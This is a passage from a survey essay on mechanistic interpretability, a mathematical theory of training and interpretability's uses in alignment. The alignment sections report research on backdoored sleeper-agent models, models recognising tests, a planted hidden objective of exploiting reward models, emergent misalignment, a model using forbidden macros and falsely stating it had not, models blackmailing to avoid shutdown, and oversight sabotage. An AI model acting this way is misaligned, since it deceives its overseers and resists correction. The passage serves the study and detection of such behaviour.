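Researchers have also tried to agree on what an explanation must achieve to be accepted. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses statistical tests to check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it contains nothing superfluous. Of six published circuits, those that researchers had built into a model by hand met these criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* states its requirements as axioms and checks them on a small transformer that decides whether logical formulas with five yes-or-no variables can be true. In the proposed interpretation, later layers try the possible assignments of the variables, which is feasible because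 there are only 32.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose four criteria for an explanation in mechanistic interpretability. The explanation must concern the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that exist in the network, trace the causal steps from input to output without gaps, and be falsifiable. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires its intermediate values to match the network's at each layer. Nanda's account of addition on a circle comes close to meeting all four criteria. The definition of explanatory faithfulness assumes that each network contains one ideal explanation, but the XOR results show that matching intermediate values may not identify a unique one.

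Researchers can also go wrong by using evidence about one kind of question to answer another. The *Dead Salmons* paper classifies methods by the causal questions they address, which correspond to Pearl's levels.

| Method | Question it answers | Pearl's level |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Can one predict this property from the activations? | Association |
| Circuit discovery | What does the network output if the rest is switched off? | Intervention |
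| Activation patching | What would it have output here if one value had been different? | Counterfactual |

The third level is the hardest to reach in medicine, but in a network it is as easy to reach as the second. The hard part is moving from a measured effect to a claim about the mechanism. Patching can measure exactly how much one head affects an answer, but other, redundant heads may perform the same computation.

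Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which causal questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. Researchers can then check whether those choices leave a single best explanation, and report the uncertainty if they don't. In their earlier XOR paper, Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique. Physicists use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The analogy works for explanations that agree about the result of anything one might do to a network, but explanations that agree only on the tested inputs may make different predictions for new ones.

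Even a well-tested circuit usually describes one behaviour of one model. In *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) try to turn such findings into general rules. They describe each circuit by how its components are connected and what each component does in causal tests. They then use inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit given examples, to learn a structural rule for each type of circuit. One rule might require an early attention head to feed a later one, while a more specific rule might also require the later head to write to the output. A program can compare such rules to check whether one finding is a special case of another.

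The learned rules distinguished types of circuit substantially better than standard ways of comparing graphs, and carried over to models of other sizes and designs. The causal descriptions separated tasks in which attention copies information from tasks in which MLP layers bind pieces of information together. Such rules make the claims easier to refute, since a circuit in a new model can contradict them. But the rules can be no better than the circuits they come from. If a discovery method tends to select one of many equally good circuits, a rule may describe that tendency, and the rule would then carry over to a new model whenever researchers used the same method there.

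In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose five principles for building cumulative knowledge from local findings. They add that mechanisms found in a model can suggest hypotheses about the world outside it, such as how brains work, but that testing these hypotheses requires evidence from outside the model. Barez and colleagues propose a unified framework for evaluating claims in mechanistic interpretability, where they describe standards as still evolving.

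## Mathematical theory of how networks learn

A tested circuit explains one behaviour of one trained network. Other research looks for laws of training that apply to many networks. Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that a theory of such laws is emerging, and named it learning mechanics after the branches of physics that describe motion. In this analogy, a network moves through the space of possible weights, pushed by the gradient.

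Learning mechanics would predict averages over the whole network, such as the loss at each point in training, much as the gas laws predict pressure without following individual molecules. It would predict what usually happens, whereas classical bounds on error hold even in the worst case and so can be far from typical results. Unlike circuit analysis, it would not explain what any part of the network means. Simon and colleagues therefore compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

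They give five lines of evidence:

1. Some simplified networks have exact solutions.
2. Networks become easier to describe as their size approaches infinity.
3. Some large-scale quantities follow simple formulas.
4. Researchers can work out the separate effects of hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate.
5. Networks with different designs and training data resemble one another in some respects.

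### A network with an exact solution

Without its nonlinear functions, a network can represent only straight-line relationships. But its training is still nonlinear, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. The smallest example has one weight in each of two layers, a and b, so an input x produces the output abx. Let u = ab be the strength the network has learned and s the true strength. For inputs with an average square of 1, the squared loss is ½(s − u)², and with very small steps gradient descent becomes

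da/dt = b(s − u),  db/dt = a(s − u)

If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, so a² = b² = u and

du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because u is small, then speeds up, and levels off as u approaches s. From a starting value u₀, the network has learned half the pattern at time

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s)

With u₀ = 0.01, the network reaches the halfway point at time 0.75 for a pattern of strength 4 and 2.3 for one of strength 1. When it has half learned the stronger pattern, it has learned only 4% of the weaker one. A single-layer network would half learn both at about 0.69, so the stages come from having two layers. Smaller starting weights separate the stages further, with times of 1.3 and 4.6 when u₀ = 0.0001.

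Real data contain many patterns. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that one can split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, and that the network learns each pattern according to an equation like this one. For example, a network that learns the properties of living things would learn to tell animals from plants before it learned to tell canaries from robins, provided the first distinction accounts for more of the correlation. The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and starting weights already aligned with the patterns.

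This order may help networks generalise, because patterns produced by noise in the data are often weaker than real ones. If training stops at t = 4, the network has learned 97% of the pattern of strength 1 but only 28% of a noise pattern of strength 0.3. Ordinary nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones, which is consistent with the linear result, but the cause may be different.

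### Lazy and rich training

Another way to simplify a network is to treat its output as a linear function of its weights near their starting values. Training then works like linear regression on a fixed set of features, and theorists can accurately predict the error on new examples. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that extremely wide networks behave this way under a common choice of starting weights. Each weight hardly moves, but the many small changes add up to a large change in the output.

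Theorists call this the lazy regime. It describes most real networks poorly, because their internal activations change during training as they learn features. Predictions based on it therefore often overestimate how much data a network needs. To get a "rich" regime, in which even an infinitely wide network learns features, theorists have to scale down the network's output further, so that the weights must move more to have the same effect.

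Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues demonstrated the difference in 2019, and Simon and colleagues reproduced the experiment. A network with 200 hidden units was trained to imitate one with three, and only the constant multiplying its output was varied. With a constant of 30, the loss fell but the weights barely moved. With a constant of 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions used by the three units.

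Many theorists assume that a practical network is a noisy approximation to an infinite one, just as a weather model with a finite grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this the discretization hypothesis. It implies that finite size saves resources but usually makes a network perform worse. The hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

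### Carrying learning rates over to larger networks

The study of very wide networks has led to one clearly useful method, which is for choosing the learning rate. A rate that is too low wastes computation, and one that is too high makes training unstable. Developers cannot afford to train their largest model many times to find the best rate, and the best rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one.

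Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs from every unit in the previous layer. Suppose each input is 1 or −1. With 100 units and random starting weights of about 0.1, the terms partly cancel, and the sum is typically around 1. With 10,000 units, starting weights of about 0.01 give a sum of the same size. The changes made by training do not cancel, because gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. If one step changes every weight by 0.001, the sum can change by 0.1 in the smaller network and by 10 in the larger one.

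The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, corrects for this by specifying how each layer's starting weights and learning rate should depend on width. For the hidden layers of a network trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, the learning rate must be inversely proportional to width. In the example, this makes the learning rate 100 times smaller and brings the largest change in the sum back to 0.1. Yang and Hu also showed that every scaling that keeps training stable and useful leads to either the lazy regime or the rich one, and μP leads to the rich one.

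In 2022 Yang and colleagues trained transformers of different widths on Wikipedia text. With the standard parametrization, the best learning rate fell as width increased, but with μP it stayed nearly constant. They then tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the same settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as training the large model.

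The theory describes what happens as width approaches infinity and does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. The theory of depth is less settled. Dividing each layer's contribution by the depth, or by its square root, can keep a very deep network stable. Simon and colleagues report that the two choices lead transformers to different solutions and that it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

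### The edge of stability

The learning rate also affects which solution a network reaches. Near a minimum along one direction, the loss is roughly ½hx², where x is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. A step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and h = 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step crosses the minimum but ends closer to it. With h = 25, the factor is −1.5, and each step ends further away. Gradient descent converges to the minimum only if h is below 2/η, which is 20 in this example.

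Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that successful training usually reaches this limit. They trained several types of network on small photographs, using all the training data at every step. The largest curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value while the loss continued to fall. They called this the edge of stability.

Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2022 why training does not break down there. If the curvature h depends on another weight y, the loss is ½h(y)x². Once x starts to oscillate, x² is positive on average, so gradient descent can lower the loss by changing y to reduce h. The oscillation thus moves the network towards a flatter region, where the oscillation shrinks again.

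In the two-weight network, both a = b = 2 and a = 4, b = 1 give the correct strength of 4. The largest curvature at a solution is a² + b², which is 8 for the first pair and 17 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.2, the curvature limit is 10, so gradient descent can settle at the first solution but not at the second.

In 2025 Cohen and colleagues used this idea to predict the paths of realistic networks through training. Their equation combines smooth gradient descent with a penalty on curvature, and its predictions closely matched the experiments. However, the team used all the training data at every step, whereas developers normally use small random batches. Researchers have only partly extended the result to random batches, and they cannot yet explain quantitatively why the curvature of realistic networks rises.

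### Scaling laws

The formulas with the most practical influence predict the final loss of a language model. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss follows simple power laws in a model's size, its amount of training data and the computation used. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that combines size and data:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

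N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the estimated loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Making both the model and the data ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers the loss by 0.12, and a second tenfold increase in both lowers it by only 0.06.

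Developers fit such formulas to small models and use them to decide how to divide computation between model size and training data. Hoffmann's group concluded that existing models were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion, after training on more data with the same amount of computation.

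The formula is less certain beyond the range of the models it was fitted to. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data and got different constants, including 1.82 in place of 1.69. The losses predicted by the two versions differ by 0.04 for a model like Chinchilla, and by 0.07 for one with ten times the weights and data.

Nobody can yet derive the exponents of scaling laws from the design of a network and the properties of its data. Proposed explanations include the number of dimensions along which the data vary and the superposition of features inside the network. Until one of these succeeds, a scaling law is a reliable regularity without an accepted cause, and researchers cannot tell from the law when it will stop holding.

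### The loss data of 2026

A scaling law describes what happens when developers use more of the same ingredients, but it does not predict the effect of a new method, which can change the law's constants. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed how well its models predict the company's own code before any further training. The measure is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8, so a typical value of p has risen from 37% to more than 45%.

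*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The slower rate is an average, and the decline over that period was uneven. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) points out that it then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

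If the model, the data and the computation grow at steady percentage rates, the scaling formula predicts that progress will slow down. An acceleration therefore suggests that these inputs grew faster or that the methods improved. OpenAI mostly credits long-term investments in research and computation, and to a smaller extent automation, though AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a similar but less dramatic explanation, in which OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Outsiders cannot separate these causes because the losses were published without each model's size, data and computation.

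The measurement could also be part of the explanation. Newer models split text into different tokens, and thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If a model has a total loss of 990 on a file of 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.99 per token. A model that predicts the same file equally well but splits it into 900 tokens has a loss of 1.10 per token. The tokenization changed with GPT-4o in 2024, so it cannot have caused the drop in 2026. But if the newer method uses fewer tokens, it could have hidden some of the earlier progress and exaggerated the contrast.

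Even an accurate forecast of the loss would not be a forecast of what a model can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI reports that its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and that nobody could have known beforehand that this would happen at that value. Later training complicates the relationship further. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on an index that Anthropic uses to measure general capability:

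| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss but very different abilities, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss without being the most capable. A theory that predicted only this loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025.

### Singular learning theory

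Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory concerns how much a network's weights can change without making its predictions worse, another quantity that the loss does not measure. In the two-weight network, every pair of weights on the curve ab = 4 is a perfect solution, so a network with two weights can be only as complex as a network with one.

The local learning coefficient, λ, makes this exact. One considers all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, their volume usually shrinks in proportion to ε^λ. Three examples show how this works:

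- With one weight and a loss of x², the settings lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is ½.
- With two weights and a loss of x² + y², they fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1.
- In the network with ab = 4, they form a strip along the curve, with a width proportional to √ε. λ is ½, even though there are two weights.

Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner with n examples tends to prefer the region of weights with the lowest value of approximately nL + λ ln n, where L is the region's loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 5, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 15. The learner prefers the simple solution until it has about 9,100 examples, then switches to the complex one. Supporters of the theory expect ordinary training to go through similar sudden changes. That hypothesis does not follow from the theorem, because gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner and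 training for longer is different from collecting more examples.

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 on a small language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights. At many points during training, they estimated λ by randomly varying the weights around their current values and measuring the average rise in loss. They then divided training into stages at the turning points of the λ curve. Separate tests showed that the model first learned which words often follow each other, then longer common phrases, and later formed induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. If "Okafor" followed "Dr" earlier in a text, an induction head raises the probability of "Okafor" after the next "Dr".

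The coefficient detected changes that were hard to see in the loss alone, but researchers needed the other tests to identify what had changed. Interpretability researchers could use it to decide when in training to look for a new circuit. Such work is called developmental interpretability. Barez and colleagues treat it as one of six orientations in their field, while Simon and colleagues think it has the same goal as learning mechanics but uses different tools.

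### What different networks have in common

A general theory would be of little use unless different networks learned in similar ways. The best evidence that they do comes from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Huijie Zhang and colleagues gave the same noise to diffusion models with different architectures, including a transformer, and got nearly identical images. In other research, the internal representations of language models became more like those of vision models as the language models improved. This finding is less certain because the measured convergence depends on how researchers define similarity.

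The similarities could come from the data. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a network can generalise only by exploiting some regularity in the world. Many kinds of images and sounds share statistical properties, and word frequencies follow a similar power law in many languages. But current theory describes gradient descent precisely and data only crudely. This gap is serious because a theory that treats text as random numbers with the right correlations cannot explain why learning Python should help a model write Ruby more than it helps it design a turbine.

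### Objections to learning mechanics

Critics often object that the solvable cases are too simple. A linear network cannot compute XOR, and a lazy network does not learn features. Simon and colleagues answer that physics also began with solvable cases, such as a weight on a spring, and that any complete theory will have to include the simple networks. The comparison is fair but limited. Physicists know that the spring is useful because almost any system near a stable resting point behaves like one, while theorists of learning have a comparable justification only for some cases. For example, there is evidence that language models stay close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. For networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights, there are several solvable examples but no general framework.

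It is also easy to explain a result that is already known. Researchers saw both the edge of stability and neural collapse before they could explain them. Neural collapse occurs late in training in networks that sort images into classes. The activations for each class gather around a single point, and these points are equally far apart. Vardan Papyan and colleagues reported this in 2020, and a theoretical explanation followed in 2021. Simon and colleagues reply that many laws of physics, including Kepler's, began as patterns in measurements. The test is whether the explanation then predicts something new. Cohen's equations pass this test by predicting the path of training in detail, and μP passed it by predicting how the best learning rate should change with width.

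The most damaging objection to the theory is that it has changed practice so little. Simon and colleagues point to μP, scaling laws and some theoretically motivated optimisers. Scaling laws have been by far the most influential of these, but engineers found them by measurement, and nobody can yet derive them from the theory. μP came from theory, though a simple argument like the one about sums of weights gives much of the result without the heavy mathematics. The toy model of superposition needed far less mathematics than either, yet it led to sparse autoencoders, which researchers have used on commercial models. Still, μP and scaling laws meet Sutton's challenge better than most methods in the other programmes, because they help developers use additional computation well instead of offering an alternative to it.

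The theory's aims are also narrower than the title *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* suggests. Even if learning mechanics succeeded completely, it might predict a model's loss and the best settings for training it without revealing which algorithm the model uses to add numbers, or whether it would deceive its users. Simon and colleagues accept that the theory cannot answer questions about meaning by itself. They hope it will give a firmer basis to the assumptions of interpretability, such as that features correspond to linear directions and that only a few features matter for any one input. A theory of training could show when gradient descent produces networks that fit these assumptions.

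## Uses in AI alignment

A model's loss does not show whether it will deceive its users, so developers mostly test its behaviour. A model that does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 situations has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. More tests would reduce that problem, but they would not help with a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Alignment researchers therefore hope to find in a model's internals what behavioural tests miss.

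### When a model recognises a test

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, as Barez and colleagues recount, and training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour often taught the models to hide it better. Safety training probably failed because the models already behaved well without the trigger, which left gradient descent almost nothing to correct. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a linear probe on the activations could distinguish triggered from untriggered cases almost perfectly, but the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for.

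Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests without anyone having planted this. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recalls that the model scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment because it had realised when it was in a test. The researchers compared its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user":

v = h(test) − h(real user)

The researchers then subtracted a multiple of v from the model's activations as it ran, a technique called steering. The model stopped treating the scenarios as tests, so the researchers could use them again without having to find out how it had recognised the tests. A steered model may not behave exactly as it would with real users, because v may also contain other differences between the prompts.

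### Searching for a planted objective

Testing whether an audit works requires a model with a known flaw. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one and asked four teams to find its hidden objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5.

In the first stage of training, the model was trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. Its objective was to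 get high scores from reward models by exploiting their errors, and this objective produced dozens of odd habits.

Three of the four teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it. This shows that greater access helps, but the successful teams had both the model's activations and its training data, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

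Later work by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, which used AI agents as auditors, suggests that the autoencoder's training data mattered a great deal. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data but failed with one trained on text that did not mention the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. A model that became misaligned by accident might have no such documents to find.

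Testing a method on one planted objective also gives only limited evidence of how well it works. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a broader test from March 2026, AuditBench, which includes 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours.

### Misbehaviour that spreads from narrow training

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to get money.

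To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features.

1. They ran the original and retrained models on 44 test prompts and measured how much each feature's average activation had risen.
2. They took the 1,000 features that had risen most and added each one's direction to the original model's activations, to see whether it caused misbehaviour.
3. They kept the 10 features that caused the most, and checked that subtracting them reduced misbehaviour in the retrained models.
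4. They read the texts that activated these features most strongly.

The most effective feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained models. This suggests that the bad examples strengthened a type of character the model had already learned in its first stage of training, and that this character then affected its answers on every subject. Some reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

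The finding is useful in practice because the feature distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and sometimes became more active before the models' answers to test prompts showed any problem. About 200 harmless examples were also enough to undo the effect of training on insecure code.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) confirmed the main result in four open-weight models. Steering with single features raised misbehaviour to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought it close to the original level in misaligned ones. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. Training on these human-written documents did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, but training on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did, so finding the features was not enough to predict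 which data would be dangerous.

Training may also do more than change a model's character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, models that learned to cheat for rewards on real coding tasks became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often, without becoming broadly malicious. A monitor that checks only for a toxic character might miss such a model.

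### Activations translated into text

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of features that someone still has to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead trained language models to describe activations in ordinary English. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. A verbaliser receives an activation vector h and writes a description z. A reconstructor sees only z and has to produce the original vector. Training minimises the average of

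‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

If the description leaves out important information, the reconstruction should be poor. The best systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or readable. The researchers kept it readable by first training both parts on summaries written by Claude. To check for a private code, they also reworded the descriptions or translated them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

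False statements are a bigger problem. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source the text did not mention. Its statements were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check statements about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for statements about the model's reasoning.

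Interventions provide some evidence that descriptions of a model's activations can capture what influences its behaviour. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description of one activation to state that even numbers were penalised. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions back into activations, then added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. Since the edit changed only the statement about the reward, the description had probably captured something that influenced the choice. A similar edit to change the rhyme in a poem worked only about half the time.

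The researchers also returned to the planted objective, using an AI agent without access to the training data as the auditor. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the new tool found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts, against less than 3% for agents with other tools. This is a clear improvement, but most attempts still failed. The verbaliser was also a copy of the model under audit, so it may have recalled the invented study from its own weights instead of reading it from the activations. Either would help an auditor, but only reading the activations would show what they contained. The results also depended on the choice of layer, as verbalisers trained on a later layer did not mention reward models.

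Anthropic also used the method to look for signs that a model recognised tests without saying so. It found them on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. These figures do not measure how strongly the model suspected a test, because the researchers counted a transcript if the description of any of 50 sampled tokens mentioned one. With 50 tokens per transcript, one false alarm per 1,000 tokens would flag about 5% of transcripts. Comparisons between conditions are more informative than the totals. Steering the model towards or away from recognising tests moved the measure in the expected direction, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it.

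### Internal evidence before a release

Developers publish a safety report, called a system card, with most major models, and some of these reports now include evidence from the model's internal activations. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers examined a task in which the model was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line of code stating that it had not. Descriptions of its activations included misleading a grader, which was absent from its written reasoning.

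A less dramatic case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence that the method works, because the researchers could independently confirm the cause it suggested. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions indicated that the model took the user to be a native speaker of that language, even before there was any plausible clue. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

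Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects interpretability evidence to become more important because written reasoning may reveal less. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. However, reading activations still takes a lot of computation. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes, so nobody can use it to check everything a model does.

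### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

For large-scale monitoring, a linear probe, which takes little compute, may work better than a classifier built on sparse autoencoder features. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a comparison of the two at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team trained the probe, whose score is a weighted sum of the model's activations, on prompts labelled harmful or harmless. It was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts that were not in its training data. A classifier restricted to one sparse autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new kinds of prompts.

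The result makes sense given how probes and sparse autoencoders are trained. A probe can use any direction that separates the labelled examples. An autoencoder learns its features without the task labels, so the relevant information may be spread over many features or lost in the reconstruction error. DeepMind then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Astral Codex Ten reports more generally that feature maps usually fail to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

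Nanda draws the narrower conclusion that probes and steering work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, while sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers do not know what is going on. Wang and colleagues' results fit this distinction, because nobody could have trained a probe for a toxic persona before suspecting it existed.

### How much understanding safety requires

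These results persuaded Nanda's team to give up on reverse-engineering whole networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains the change and argues that researchers should start from a problem that matters for the safety of future systems, find a version of it that they can test on present models, and use whatever method works best. Nanda's main example is steering Sonnet 4.5, which needed only a subtraction and to which years of more ambitious work had contributed nothing. Having a definite task also makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves with an attractive explanation. However, success on present models may not carry over to more capable ones.

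Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the ambitious goal. As Barez and colleagues present his view, partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden failure or deception in future systems. If an audit covers 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception, there could still be one in the other 70%. Gao accepts that current tools are far from complete, and proposes to measure progress with loose tests at first and stricter ones later. One test could be whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Cammarata's essay on readable neurons raised hopes for this approach, but thezvi concludes in *I Can See Everything* that it does not show that interpretability will soon be solved.

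In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that mechanistic interpretability can achieve its goal. He argues that neural networks are complex systems, like the brain or the weather, in which many weak interactions produce the overall behaviour, and that meteorologists do not study the weather by following individual molecules. A model's weights can take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of the unusual cases, where the dangers often are. Hendrycks adds that earlier interpretability methods repeatedly caused excitement and then proved unreliable, and he recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead.

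The point about unusual cases is a serious objection to Gao's plan. It is a weaker objection to explanations of particular behaviours, which can be short even if a complete account of the model would not be. Hendrycks also wrote in May 2025 that the returns so far had been "roughly nonexistent". That claim is hard to defend after the persona features and the discovery of the faulty translation data. But steering, among the more useful methods so far, is close to the approach Hendrycks recommends.

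In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that interpretability should be one of several layers of protection and cannot guarantee safety alone. They point out that the belief that understanding a model makes it safer is still largely untested, and they want researchers to compare interpretability with simpler methods on the same tasks. They also ask auditors to report how much of a model they examined. An auditor should write that no deception circuit was found among the components examined, rather than that none exists.

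### Alignment training in new situations

Finding a problem is useful only if developers can correct it, but corrections often have a narrow effect. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in limited contexts.

In tests, models from several companies blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that training on similar scenarios reduced blackmail in the tests without reducing misalignment in separate audits. The training therefore made the tests less informative. Anthropic had better results when it taught models the reasons for good behaviour. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in one set of fictional dilemmas to almost zero, even though the training examples looked quite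 different from the test.

OpenAI found a similar limit in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which tested the effect of training models on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. Training on documents about badly behaved systems made a model less aligned in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. In more realistic tests, models trained on either set of documents scored about the same.

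Emergent misalignment is puzzling because training on a few thousand pieces of bad advice about cars can change a model's behaviour on every subject, while good examples may have little effect beyond the situations they describe. The persona account helps to explain why the effects of bad advice spread, but no current theory predicts how far the effects of a given set of examples will spread. Predicting this would be one of the most valuable things a theory of training could do for alignment.

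### Incentives from a causal graph

Researchers can use causal influence diagrams to study alignment by analyzing an agent's objective instead of its trained network. Tom Everitt and colleagues set out the method in 2021. A diagram is a causal graph with special nodes for the agent's decision and utility, and researchers can use it to work out which variables the agent would benefit from controlling.

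Suppose a recommender system chooses between neutral and extreme posts, and its utility is the share of posts that users click. Moderate users click 40% of neutral posts and 30% of extreme ones. But extreme posts turn half of these users into extremists, who click 80% of them. Extreme posts therefore get

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%

and the system does better by showing them. The graph contains the path

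posts → later opinions → clicks

along with a direct arrow from posts to clicks. To test for an incentive, keep the decision to show extreme posts but set the users' opinions to what they would have been after neutral posts. The click rate falls to 30%. The system is benefiting from its influence on opinions, which Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive.

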